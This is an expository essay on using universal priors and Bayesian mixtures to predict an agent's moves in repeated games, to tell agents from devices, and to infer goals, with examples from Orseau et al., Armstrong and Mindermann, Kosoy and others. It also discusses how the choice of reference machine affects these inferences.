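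More data may not fix this. Suppose an agent always chooses action A. The observer considers two equally likely types, the true one and one that picks A or B at random. Each round adds 1 to the true type's sum and 1/2 to the random type's, so their shares stay at 2/3 and 1/3 forever. The paper proves that the additive rule finds the correct probabilities if, on average over time, the types stop randomising and stop choosing the same actions as each other.

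### The price of not knowing the policy

Log loss is one way to measure how much worse the observer predicts than someone who knew the agent's policy from the start. The log loss of a prediction is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. The loss is 0 bits for a move predicted with certainty, 1 bit for a move given probability 1/2, and 2 bits for a move given probability 1/4. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the total loss over a game is −log₂ of the probability given to the agent's whole series of moves.

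By dominance, the universal mixture gives any series of moves at least w(π) times the probability that policy π gives it. Taking logarithms of both sides yields

total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of π + log₂(1/w(π))

With w(π) = 2^(−K(π)), the last term is K(π), so the observer loses at most K(π) bits more than someone who used π throughout, however long the game lasts. This bound holds for every possible series of moves, not just on average, and for every policy on the list, whether or not that policy is the true one.

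In the four-round example, the mixture of five types lost log₂(23/2.25), or about 3.35 bits, more than half of it on the defection in round 3. Tit-for-tat predicted every move with certainty and lost nothing. The mixture's excess loss relative to a policy always equals the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's current share to its initial share. Tit-for-tat's share is already 8/9 and can't exceed 1, so the excess can grow by at most about 0.17 bits more, to log₂(23/2), or about 3.52 bits. This limit is less than tit-for-tat's code length of 5 bits because the example leaves out all other policies.

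If the policy is deterministic, an observer who always predicts the move it considers more likely can be wrong at most K(π) times, because each wrong prediction adds at least 1 bit to the observer's total log loss, which cannot exceed K(π) bits.

Even someone who knows a randomising agent's policy will make mistakes in predicting it, so the observer should be judged by the extra mistakes it makes. Suppose a policy of complexity 20 bits takes the less likely of two actions 5 per cent of the time. Over 10,000 rounds, someone who knows the policy makes about 500 wrong guesses. A general bound in Leike's thesis allows the observer about 263 more on average. When the true probabilities stay well away from 1/2, a sharper bound allows only about 31 more, however many rounds are played.

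### Solomonoff's bound on squared error

Solomonoff's own convergence result concerns the predicted probabilities themselves. Let μ be the true distribution over sequences of 0s and 1s, and suppose that μ is computable. In the form that Hutter gives, the result is

expected sum over all t of (M's probability that symbol t is 0 − the true probability)² ≤ ½ · ln 2 · K(μ) + a constant

Both probabilities are conditional on the symbols before t, and the expectation is over sequences drawn from μ. The sum counts only the error on the symbol 0, and including the error on 1 would roughly double it. The factor ln 2 converts K(μ) from bits to natural-logarithm units. The constant appears because M gives each string at least 2^(−K(μ)) times its true probability only up to a constant factor.

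This follows from the log-loss bound. The expected excess loss in each round is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true prediction and M's. In natural logarithms, this divergence is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities. The divergences sum to at most ln 2 · K(μ) plus a constant, so the squared errors sum to at most half of that.

For a distribution of complexity 20 bits, the bound is about 6.9, leaving aside the constant. An error larger than 0.1 contributes more than 0.01 to the sum, so an infinite sequence has at most about 690 such errors on average. But as Hutter points out, the bound doesn't limit when they occur. An agent might follow a simple pattern for a million rounds and then change, and the errors would come after the change.

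The universal mixture always allows for a switch to defection, because a program that switches in round t needs only about K(t) extra bits. Leike therefore describes the convergence as both fast and slow. M makes few errors in total when predicting a computable sequence, but its probability for the correct next symbol approaches 1 more slowly than any computable rate.

A small error in a probability can still be large in proportion to it. In one of Hutter's examples, restated in terms of agents, the observer considers two policies. The true one defects in round t with probability 1/(2t³) and the other with probability 1/(2t²). Under either policy, the agent may well never defect, in which case the observer can't tell the two apart. If they started with equal weights, the wrong policy then keeps about 44 per cent. In round 100, the true probability of a defection is one in two million, but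 the observer's estimate is about 45 times as high. This factor grows roughly in proportion to t, even though the difference between the estimate and the true probability shrinks towards zero. An observer with a great deal to lose from a single defection could therefore be far too cautious.

### Merging of opinions

The bounds so far concern only the next move. The observer may also want to know whether the agent will ever defect again, which depends on infinitely many moves. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem in 1962 that covers such questions. Here P is the true distribution over infinite sequences and Q is the observer's. The theorem requires P to be absolutely continuous with respect to Q, which means that every event with positive probability under P also has positive probability under Q. Then, with P-probability 1, the total variation distance between their predictions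 about the entire future tends to zero. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event, conditional on the history so far.

Dominance implies absolute continuity, so a universal mixture merges with every policy on its list. The theorem still applies when the agent's behaviour changes over time. Meulemans and colleagues emphasise that the true distribution can include another agent that is also learning. They also extend the theorem to semimeasures, so it covers an agent that may stop acting.

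Applying the theorem to a game takes one more step, because the agent responds to the observer. Combining any rule for choosing the observer's moves with the agent's true policy gives a true distribution over both players' moves. Combining the same rule with the mixture gives the observer's distribution. The probabilities of the observer's own moves are the same in both distributions and cancel in their ratio, so the mixture still dominates with the same constant. The observer therefore learns how the agent will behave along the history that their moves actually produce.

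The theorem needs less than dominance. Leike gives an example that amounts to an agent that cooperates with probability 2/3 until its first defection and then flips a fair coin forever. An observer who is certain that the agent flips a fair coin from the start assigns t cooperative moves in a row a probability (3/4)^t times the true one. Dominance fails because this ratio falls below any fixed positive fraction as t grows. But the agent eventually defects with probability 1, and after that the observer's predictions are exactly right.

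When absolute continuity fails, the observer may still predict well one move at a time. Suppose the agent chooses each move by flipping a biased coin, and cooperates with an uncomputable probability r. The event that the long-run share of cooperation equals r has probability 1 in reality but probability 0 under M, so the two distributions never merge. However, M dominates coins with rational biases arbitrarily close to r, and Leike shows that this is enough for M's average error in predicting the next move to tend to zero. Changing the prior would not solve the failure to merge, because no single distribution merges with every possible biased coin.

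The phrase "with probability 1" also allows exceptions. Hutter considers a list of two coins, one with probability 1/4 of landing heads and the other with probability 3/4. If they start with equal weight and the results alternate forever, the observer's probability for the actual next result keeps switching between 1/2 and 3/8, and neither coin's weight approaches 1. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because each coin has probability zero of producing that sequence.

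QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* presents the merging theorem as a result about two people with different priors who watch the same data. If each gives positive probability to every event that the other does, both can expect their predictions to converge. Two observers meet this condition if they give positive weight to the same list of policies, however different those weights are. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so they may have to watch for a long time before they agree.

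### Programs that behave alike

Even if the observer knew the agent's policy exactly, it wouldn't know which program the agent was running. Two programs that give the same probabilities after every history get the same multiplier in every round, so the ratio between their weights never changes.

Suppose the small language in the running example also has a 9-bit program for tit-for-tat, which stores all the observer's moves but uses only the last one. The 5-bit program starts with 16 times as much weight as the 9-bit program, and it will still have 16 times as much after a million rounds because no behaviour could favour either program. Their relative posterior weight depends only on the prior. The same is true of two programs that pursue different goals but always act alike.

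Such programs affect predictions only through their combined weight. If a distribution appears in the list more than once, Meulemans and colleagues add the weights of its entries. In the example, the second program would raise tit-for-tat's starting weight from 2/64 to 2.125/64. A policy that many programs can produce therefore starts with more weight than its shortest program alone would give it.

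If two programs behave alike only for a while, the ratio of their weights stays fixed until their behaviour differs. "Tit-for-tat until round 1,000, then always defect" keeps a fixed ratio to ordinary tit-for-tat for 1,000 rounds, but round 1,001 can eliminate one of them. Likewise, the ratio between tit-for-tat and grim trigger stays at 2 to 1 as long as the observer cooperates.

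## Telling an agent from a device, and inferring its goal

A universal mixture over policies predicts an agent's moves without reference to goals. The observer may still want to know whether the other party has a goal and what it is, for example to help it or bargain with it. "Type" then has the richer sense introduced with Harsanyi, which includes the goal that produces the policy, so the prior has to cover goals as well as policies.

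### Two descriptions of one system

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways of predicting what a system will do. The physical stance uses the system's construction and the laws of physics. The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent that chooses its actions based on its beliefs and desires. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns these stances into two sets of hypotheses that compete under Bayes' rule. A device is a policy in the sense used so far. An agent is a utility function, which assigns a value to each history, plus the assumption that the system acts to get as much of that value as it can.

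Three of Dennett's examples show how the competition works. Newton's laws describe a falling stone better than a wish to reach the ground does, because the wish leaves the stone's parabolic path unexplained. The policy network in the Go program AlphaGo picks strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it consists mostly of a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally long.

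To make length count in the general case, Orseau and colleagues build one mixture for devices and another for agents:

M_d(moves) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(d)) · d(moves) over all computable devices d

M_g(moves) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(u)) · π_u(moves) over all computable utility functions u

Here ℓ is program length in bits, and π_u is the policy of an approximately rational agent with utility function u. All probabilities are conditional on what the system has observed. The prior penalizes a device hypothesis for the length of its whole input-output rule, but it penalizes an agent hypothesis only for the length of its utility function, not for the planning.

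The observer starts with even odds between the two mixtures, so Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | history) = M_g(moves) / (M_d(moves) + M_g(moves))

The same calculation ranks the possible goals, because each u has a posterior weight proportional to 2^(−ℓ(u)) · π_u(moves). Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a goal from behaviour. With a Solomonoff prior over utility functions, it becomes universal inverse reinforcement learning, which Orseau and colleagues describe as inverting AIXI. It infers rewards from actions, whereas AIXI uses rewards to choose actions.

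The observer must also model the agent's beliefs, because the best action for a given goal depends on how the agent expects the world to respond. In this framework, the agent may either know its environment or learn about it by updating a mixture of possible environments. In both cases, the observer assumes that it has described the agent's beliefs correctly when it infers the goal.

### Averaging over the error rate

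Orseau and colleagues allow for mistakes with an error rate ε, as in the earlier example with the five types. The agent takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and one of the other actions with probability ε, choosing at random within each group.

The observer doesn't know ε, so it averages over all values from 0 to 1, treating them as equally likely. Suppose that the agent has made T moves, of which T⁺ were optimal for u and T⁻ were not. The part of the likelihood that depends on ε then averages to

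∫₀¹ (1 − ε)^(T⁺) · ε^(T⁻) dε = 1 / [ (T + 1) · C(T, T⁺) ]

where C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose which T⁺ of the T moves were optimal. To get the full likelihood, one also divides by the number of tied actions at each step.

For example, suppose an agent with four possible actions makes 20 moves, each step has a single best action for goal u, and the agent takes it 18 times. The integral is 1/(21 × 190), or 1/3,990. Each of the two errors could have been any of three actions, which contributes a factor of 1/9, so the likelihood is about 1 in 36,000. An observer who knew that ε was 0.1 would assign these moves six times the probability, so not knowing the error rate lowers the log-likelihood by about 2.6 bits. If the agent chose at random among the four actions, the probability of these moves would be about one in a trillion.

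### Six trajectories through a gridworld

Orseau and colleagues tested the idea in a small simulated grid, where a triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenter chooses its path. The agent mixture gives equal weight to four goals, one for reaching each balloon.

A device in this world reacts only to its last action and to what is in the cell ahead, which may be a wall, a balloon of one of four colours, or nothing. That makes 24 situations and over 100 trillion deterministic rules. The device mixture also allows random reactions, and averages over all possible action probabilities in each situation. As a result, if the triangle has been in a situation n times and moved left k of those times, the mixture gives "left" a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 4) the next time.

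The table gives each mixture's log loss over the whole path, in natural logarithms instead of bits, so a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Path | Device loss | Agent loss | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Over 200 million to 1 for a device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | About 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
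| Moves along the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Over 30 million to 1 for a device |
| Changes goal on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | About 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | About 12 to 1 for a device |

For the path along the walls, the published losses favour a device much more strongly than the published posterior does, and the table uses the posterior's more cautious figure. A wish to avoid walls might also seem to explain the path. The slow trip to the blue balloon is classified as an agent's because the balloon is hard to reach and random reactions to the cell ahead would rarely lead there.

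To handle the path with a change of goal, Orseau and colleagues added agents to the mixture that switch to a different goal at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), since people often change their minds on the way to something. When no switch occurs, this adds at most ln(t + 1) to the loss. Without these agents, the agent mixture's loss on this path is 92.14, and the odds favour a device by about a trillion to one. Whether an observer concludes that the system is an agent thus depends on what kinds of agent the observer has thought of.

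The method has a weakness when movement is random. The posterior probability of a device is 92 per cent, but giving each of the four moves equal probability would have led to a loss of 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is lower than that of either mixture. As with the short lists of types earlier, the poor fit of both descriptions shows up in the losses but not in the posterior.

The experiments test the comparison between the two kinds of description, but they don't test a universal prior over goals. With four goals of equal weight, the prior adds only ln 4, or 1.4 nats, to the loss for the right goal. If the magenta goal had needed a 20-bit program, the prior would have added 13.9 nats, and the comparison would have favored the device mixture on the straight path unless that mixture's loss had risen too.

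### The interpreter problem

With universal priors, the distinction between agents and devices becomes less clear, because a device can be any program, including one that contains a utility function and a planning procedure and outputs the actions the procedure selects. Orseau and colleagues call such a procedure an interpreter for agents. If the interpreter takes c bits, an agent whose utility function has length ℓ(u) can also be written as a device of length ℓ(u) + c. This follows from the invariance theorem, by which translating between two ways of writing programs adds a fixed number of bits.

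The agent and its copy among the devices behave alike, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. Summing over all utility functions gives M_d ≥ 2^(−c) · M_g, so the odds for "agent" can never exceed 2^c to 1. If the interpreter is 10 bits long (c = 10), the observer could never be more than 99.9 per cent sure that it faces an agent, however much purposeful behaviour it sees. A 200-bit interpreter would impose no practical limit. c depends on the programming language, and would be very small in a language with planning as a built-in command.

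Orseau and colleagues consider the speed prior as one possible fix, since it also penalises programs for the time they take to run. A device that plans internally is then penalised for the time its planning takes, so it can no longer imitate every agent with only a fixed penalty. But the prior still doesn't penalise agents for planning. If any device can also be written as an agent, for example with a utility function that rewards doing what the device would do, then everything may look like an agent.

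To compensate, the paper suggests giving each utility function the weight 2^(−2ℓ(u)) instead of 2^(−ℓ(u)). A 20-bit goal then starts at 2^(−40) and a 50-bit goal at 2^(−100). This penalises contrived utility functions, which are long because they contain a description of a whole device, but it penalises real goals of the same length just as heavily. The paper doesn't derive the factor of 2, and its experiments don't test it.

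### A goal or its opposite

Even an observer who is certain they are facing an agent has to separate what the agent wants from how well the agent pursues it. Modeling errors as random slips is convenient, but people also make systematic mistakes. If someone repeatedly gives in to temptation, an observer who allows only for random slips will conclude that the person wanted to give in.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine the case where the kind of irrationality is also unknown. They describe an agent by a planner p and a reward function R. The planner is any function that turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all the agent's skills and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. To make the observer's task easier, they assume it already knows π completely.

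Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because some planner ignores the reward function it is given and returns that policy. An observer who wants to help therefore cannot rule out large regret, where regret is how much less reward a course of action earns than the best one would have. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the observer does, some compatible reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst regret possible.

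A universal prior would normally resolve such ambiguity by favouring short descriptions. Here it fails, because some useless pairs are among the shortest. Let p_π be the planner that always returns π. Let p_g be the greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and −p_g its opposite, which takes the action with the lowest. Let R_π be the reward function that pays 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else. For an agent that always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the compatible pairs include these:

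| Planner | Reward function | Reading of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| p_g | Its own points this round | It wants points and knows how to get them |
| p_π | 0 | It wants nothing and defects regardless |
| p_g | R_π | It wants to defect for its own sake |
| −p_g | −R_π | It hates defecting and always does what it hates |
| −p_g | Minus its own points this round | It wants to lose points and always fails |

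The proof that the three pairs built from π are short has two steps. Applying a planner to a reward function is a simple operation, so any program for a compatible pair (p, R) yields a program for π that is only a few bits longer, say a bits. Conversely, a short routine turns a program for π into one for (p_π, 0), at a cost of perhaps b bits. Therefore

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(π) + b ≤ K(p, R) + a + b

for every compatible pair, including whichever one is correct. The same argument works for (p_g, R_π) and (−p_g, −R_π).

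Reversing both parts of a pair causes a similar problem. If −p is the planner that does with R what p does with −R, then (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R), and a program needs only a few bits to reverse both signs. An agent's true goal and its exact opposite therefore have nearly equal prior weight, and no behaviour can distinguish them.

In the model of random slips in *Agents and Devices*, the same moves can be equally likely under opposite goals. Suppose an agent with two possible moves defects 20 times in a row. If its goal is to gain points each round, all 20 moves were optimal, and averaging over the error rate ε gives a likelihood of 1/21. If its goal is to lose points, all 20 were errors, but the likelihood is still 1/21 because the average includes agents whose error rate is close to 1. An observer can break the tie by assuming that ε is below 1/2, but the 20 moves provide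 no support for that assumption.

The theorem depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the correct pair has the code "0" and every other pair has an extremely long code. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by requiring the language to be reasonable, meaning that it needs only a few bits to express operations such as reversing a sign. They concede that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

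They also conjecture, without proof, that the pair a person would consider correct is much longer than the useless ones. One argument is that a correct account of human bias would need a great deal of numerical detail, for example to explain why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Another is that people disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. This evidence is about humans, so the conjecture may be false for simpler agents. In the table, for example, the natural reading of the defector is about as short as the others.

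None of this affects predictions when the policy is known. When the observer has seen only some of the agent's behaviour, a simple goal can still help it predict the rest. But to satisfy the agent's goal, the observer needs to know the goal's sign, and under a universal prior the two signs remain almost equally probable.

### Two possible repairs

Armstrong and Mindermann respond by adding "normative assumptions" about goals or planners, which observation alone cannot supply. People routinely infer one another's preferences and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. The assumptions need to be weak enough to allow for real biases but strong enough to exclude the useless pairs. Assuming that people are rational apart from random noise is too strong, while a preference for simplicity is too weak. One compromise they mention starts with a noisily rational planner and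 lets a learning system adjust it to fit what people do.

This reply seems right, but it limits what an observer can infer from a universal prior, because conclusions about goals now depend on a premise that no amount of observed behaviour will correct if it is wrong.

Another reply is to penalize running time as well as length, but by itself this does little to disfavor the useless pairs relative to the correct one. The pair (−p, −R) takes almost exactly as long to run as (p, R), since it does the same work and reverses two signs. The planner p_π also needs hardly any extra time, because it can contain the correct pair, run it once and ignore whatever reward function it receives.

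Many apparent biases may be sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited time and memory. If so, an observer could look for the goal that an agent's behaviour serves best within those limits. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this is extremely hard in practice, and that defining rationality by the environment in which humans evolved would assume that people want roughly what evolution selected for.

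### Kosoy's score

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy disputes the conclusion that behaviour cannot reveal goals. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a survey of her research programme, she names Armstrong and Mindermann's argument and takes the opposite view. Her proposal compares the length of a goal with how hard it is to achieve that goal as well as the agent does:

score of U = 2^(−K(U)) / P(a policy drawn from a universal prior does at least as well by U as the agent's policy)

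The probability of a goal is proportional to its score. A goal scores well if its description is short and few fairly simple policies achieve it as well as the agent does.

The denominator comes from *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, where it appears as a measure of intelligence:

g = −log P( loss of a random policy ≤ loss of the agent's policy )

The definition uses losses, so lower is better, and the inequality reverses if it is written with utilities. The loss is an expected value under a prior about the world, and the article recommends a simplicity prior for drawing the random policy. The factor 2^(−K(U)) appears not in this definition but in *PreDCA*, an account of Kosoy's plan for an AI system that would identify its user and infer what they want. A reader noticed that the inequality in that account pointed the wrong way, and the author corrected it.

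In bits, the score is −log₂ of the denominator minus K(U). Suppose the agent's policy has complexity 500 bits, the goal U takes 40 bits to state, and policies that do at least as well by U have a total prior weight of 2^(−300). U then scores 300 − 40 = 260 bits. The contrived goal "do exactly what this agent does" takes about 500 bits to state, and the policies that achieve it have a total weight of about 2^(−500), so it scores about zero. If a goal gives every outcome the same utility, all policies do equally well by it and its score is at most zero. The opposite of U scores about −40, because almost every policy does at least as well by it as the agent does.

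The universal prior in the denominator is essential. If one instead drew policies by choosing each move at random, the weight of policies that copy the agent would halve with each round of a two-move game. The contrived goal would score about 2,000 − 500 = 1,500 bits after 2,000 rounds and keep rising. Under a universal prior, the weight of the agent's policy never falls below about 2^(−500).

The score thus rejects all the useless pairs, but only by leaving out the planner. It relies on the assumption that an agent's behaviour achieves its goal unusually well. This is plausible, and it is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary. If an agent pursued U but systematically failed to achieve it, the score would assign it the wrong goal.

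The score also works poorly for very capable agents because, as a comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out, general planning programs can be short. If a 100-bit planner does as well as the agent when given the 40-bit goal U, policies that match the agent have a weight of at least about 2^(−140), and the score can't exceed 100 bits, however good the agent is. Letting the planner search further hardly lengthens it, because a few bits can specify an enormous number of steps. Kosoy agrees and regards the version based on K as a toy model. She expects a realistic version to include computing time in its measure of complexity, so that a short program with an astronomically long search would no longer count as simple.

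A high score also does not identify a single goal. Kosoy had conjectured that it nearly would, but she accepted a counterexample in the same discussion: changing the value U gives to whatever follows an action the agent never takes does not affect how well the agent does. When two goals fit equally well, the one with the shorter definition scores higher. A comment on *PreDCA* gives an example in which human behaviour serves two goals about equally, one defined by certain chemical states in the brain and the other by what people would value if they were much wiser. The chemical definition is probably shorter, so it would get the higher score.

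### Whether agency depends on a frame

All these methods rely on choices made before any evidence arrives, including the programming language and the set of possible goals. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame, a set of prior commitments that are ultimately arbitrary.

They start from a common definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that the observer has to make a separate decision to apply each condition. The boundary of a person using a stick could be at the hand or at the tip of the stick. Whether part of a system originates its actions can depend on which variables the observer includes in a causal model. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20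 degrees could have the goal of doing so, so the observer needs a rule for which goals are meaningful. A fixed rule that maps inputs to outputs is adaptive if any change of output counts as adapting, but not if adapting means changing the rule.

The argument about goals is the strongest of these, and the results above support it. A reward function of zero is consistent with any behaviour. Simplicity alone doesn't exclude it, and the methods that do exclude it add an assumption. The posterior in *Agents and Devices: A Relative Definition of Agency* is explicitly a subjective probability.

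However, the general claim goes further than the arguments for it. Abel and colleagues say they have no formal definition of a frame and no proof. Some of their supporting claims are only that two reasonable frames sometimes disagree, which doesn't show that every measurement depends significantly on the frame. In a repeated game, for instance, the rules already specify which moves belong to the agent, so the boundary problem hardly arises.

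Dependence on a frame also doesn't make the choice of frame arbitrary. Abel and colleagues suggest that one might choose between frames by how well they predict or explain. The losses in the gridworld measure how well each frame predicts, and the differences were sometimes large. After 25 steps in a circle, an observer who began by thinking an agent a thousand times as likely as a device would still have put the odds that the triangle was a device at more than 200,000 to 1.

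## How the reference machine changes the answer

The code lengths in the running example come from an invented language, and every universal prior likewise depends on a choice of language. The usual reassurance is the invariance theorem, which limits how much the length of the shortest program for anything can differ between two languages. The limit is a constant, so it matters less as evidence accumulates, but an observer who sees only a few dozen moves may never have enough evidence to make it negligible.

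### The compiler argument

Let U and V be two universal machines of the kind that define Kolmogorov complexity. Since U can imitate any machine, some fixed string e makes it imitate V:

U(ep) = V(p) for every program p

Here ep means e followed by p, and the usual name for e is a compiler. Take any object x, and let p be its shortest program on V, which has K_V(x) bits. The string ep makes U produce x, and its length is K_V(x) + a, where a is the length of e. The shortest program for x on U can't be longer than this, so

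K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + a

V is universal too, so it has a compiler for U, of some length b, and the same argument gives

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + b

The two complexities therefore differ by at most the larger of a and b for every x, a result known as the invariance theorem. Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, states the inequality separately for each direction, which is useful because a and b can be very different. The argument also covers policies, since a program can specify a policy as well as a string.

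A universal prior turns these lengths into weights. If one policy's shortest program gets *c* bits longer and another's stays the same, the odds between them change by a factor of 2^c. If both lengths change, one program can get up to *a* bits longer while the other gets up to *b* bits shorter. The theorem therefore allows the odds to change by a factor of up to 2^(a + b), and its proof does not require *a* or *b* to be small.

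### Tit-for-tat at 15 bits

Suppose a second machine has the same codes for four of the five types, but its code for tit-for-tat is 15 bits long instead of 5, perhaps because it has no command for copying an input. The starting weight of tit-for-tat falls from 2/64 to 2/65,536. The observer again plays C, D, C, C, the agent again plays C, C, D, C, and the types make no mistakes.

As before, only tit-for-tat and the fair coin are consistent with the moves in the four rounds. Tit-for-tat has 89 per cent of the weight on the original machine but only 0.8 per cent on the second, and the coin has the rest in each case. After watching the same moves, an observer using the original machine therefore expects the agent to cooperate in round 5 with probability 94 per cent, while an observer using the second machine expects it with probability just over 50 per cent.

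If both players go on cooperating, the odds develop as follows:

| After round | Tit-for-tat costs 5 bits | Tit-for-tat costs 15 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 1 for the coin | 2,048 to 1 for the coin |
| 4 | 8 to 1 for tit-for-tat | 128 to 1 for the coin |
| 10 | 512 to 1 for tit-for-tat | 2 to 1 for the coin |
| 11 | 1,024 to 1 for tit-for-tat | Even |
| 14 | 8,192 to 1 for tit-for-tat | 8 to 1 for tit-for-tat |

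On the second machine, tit-for-tat reaches odds of 8 to 1 in round 14, ten rounds later than on the first. Each extra bit adds one round because every round halves the coin's weight and leaves tit-for-tat's unchanged. The observer's total log loss can now exceed that of someone who knew the policy from the start by about 13.4 bits, instead of 3.5.

The delay is longer when the evidence is weaker. If the agent slips 5 per cent of the time, the correct noisy version of tit-for-tat gains only about 0.71 bits per round over the fair coin, so ten extra bits take about 14 rounds to make up. Telling a coin that cooperates 60 per cent of the time from a fair one yields about 0.03 bits per round on average, so ten bits take more than 300 rounds. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger behave identically until the observer defects, so the machine's preference between them stays in place until then.

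The choice of reference machine can therefore determine which type an observer infers from a short encounter. After ten rounds, one observer is almost certain of having met tit-for-tat, while the other still thinks a coin-flipping player is twice as likely. A difference of ten bits is little more than one character in a language written in ordinary text, at 8 bits per character, so a slightly longer command name could have the same effect.

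### What the constant leaves open

The theorem applies when one fixes the two machines first and then lets the data grow. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that the guarantee disappears if one fixes the sequence first and then picks the machines, because the difference between the sequence's complexities on the two machines can then be anything. The same holds for the ratio between the probabilities that two universal priors give the sequence.

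For a fixed pair of machines, the average disagreement per round shrinks as the record grows. If two priors differ by a factor of 1,024 in the probability they give to the whole record, they differ by an average factor of 2 per round over ten rounds, but only about 1.007 over a thousand. An observer with a thousand rounds of data therefore has much less reason to care which machine it uses than an observer with ten.

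Defenders of universal priors usually answer by appealing to convergence. Any two of these priors dominate each other, so by the merging theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, their predictions converge with probability 1. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) accepts this result for the uncomputable priors but denies that it extends to computable approximations. Even for the uncomputable priors, the result allows exceptions, and according to Sterkenburg, every pair has sequences on which their predictions never converge. The theorem also gives no bound on how long convergence takes, which an observer in a ten-round game would need.

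### Building a machine to order

It is easy to design a universal machine that favours whatever one likes. Müller starts with an ordinary machine and a string s of a million coin flips, which almost certainly has no short description. He then defines a second machine by two rules:

- If the program is 0, print s.
- If the program is 1 followed by p, do what the ordinary machine does with p.

The second machine is universal because it can run any program for the ordinary machine by adding one bit to it. But it gives s a probability of more than 1/2, while the ordinary machine gives it about 2^(−1,000,000).

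The same trick works for types of agent. A "turncoat" plays tit-for-tat for 1,000 rounds and then always defects. Suppose its shortest program in the original language has 25 bits, 20 more than tit-for-tat's. After 1,000 rounds of tit-for-tat play, the observer still puts the odds against the turncoat at about a million to one. A new language could give the turncoat the code 0 and put a 1 in front of every other code. The turncoat's weight would then be 1/2 and tit-for-tat's 1/64. Both types predict the same moves for the first 1,000 rounds, so the odds would stay at 32 to 1 for the turncoat, and the observer would expect the agent to defect in the next round with a probability of about 97 per cent.

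Leike and Hutter (2015) give the general rule in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. A universal prior remains universal if all its weights are multiplied by a positive fraction q and at most 1 − q is added to the weight of one chosen hypothesis, because every hypothesis still has positive weight. With q = 0.001, the chosen type can have 99.9 per cent of the total, while the weight of every other type falls by a factor of 1,000, or only about ten bits. Leike and Hutter use this lemma mainly to build priors that distort how an agent acts, but it applies equally to an observer who only predicts.

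Wood and colleagues showed that every choice of lower semicomputable weights corresponds to some universal machine. Sterkenburg therefore treats choosing a machine and choosing the prior weights as the same decision. Someone who picks only a programming language has still taken a view on which types are likely.

A machine rigged to favour a type can't restore that type's weight once the evidence has ruled it out. If grim trigger gets the code 0 instead, it starts with about 75 per cent of the weight among the five types, but its weight still drops to zero in round 4, when the agent cooperates after the observer's defection. The choice of machine matters most between types that fit the record equally well so far but predict different actions next.

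### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed this problem in 1955 without reference to computers. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone has observed it, or blue and nobody has yet. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the problem is to explain why we should expect the next one to be green rather than blue.

Whether "all emeralds are green" is the simpler hypothesis depends on which operations are basic in the programming language. Neth compares two programs in Python. One prints 0 forever and takes two lines, while the other prints ten 0s and then 1s forever and needs a counter and several more lines. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" universal machine, the second sequence has the shorter program, so after ten 0s, the prior built on that machine can predict a 1.

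The turncoat is a grue-like agent. A language could lack words for "cooperate" and "defect" and instead have "cofect", which means cooperating up to round 1,000 and defecting afterwards, and "defoperate", which means the reverse. In that language, the turncoat has a very short description because it always cofects. The agent that always cooperates needs a longer description because it cofects for 1,000 rounds and then defoperates. Which agent is simpler therefore depends on the language, and nothing in the definition of a universal machine favours either language.

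A universal prior improves on Goodman's situation in one respect, by limiting the total number of grue-like mistakes. Its weights add up to at most 1, so even a machine that favours grue-like hypotheses can give more than 1 per cent to fewer than a hundred switching rounds. If always-cooperate has a 30-bit program on such a machine, the observer will wrongly call defection the likelier move at most 30 times, however long the game. But this limit gives no reason to expect a green emerald tomorrow, because somebody can pick the machine so that any particular round is one of the 30.

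### The search for a natural machine

Most people feel that using the rigged machines above is cheating. The constant would matter less if we could define what makes a machine natural, and researchers have tried several definitions.

One proposal is to require a very small machine, which leaves little room to build in a preference for particular hypotheses. *A Computable Measure of Algorithmic Probability by Finite Approximations* (2015) derives a string's probability from the output of all Turing machines with two symbols and at most k states, rather than from a single universal machine. There are finitely many of these machines, and each has a known time limit, so a program can calculate the result. A string of n symbols needs at most n states, so every string gets a positive probability once k is large enough. However, this approach measures simplicity by the number of states in a Turing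 machine, and a different model of computation would rank hypotheses differently.

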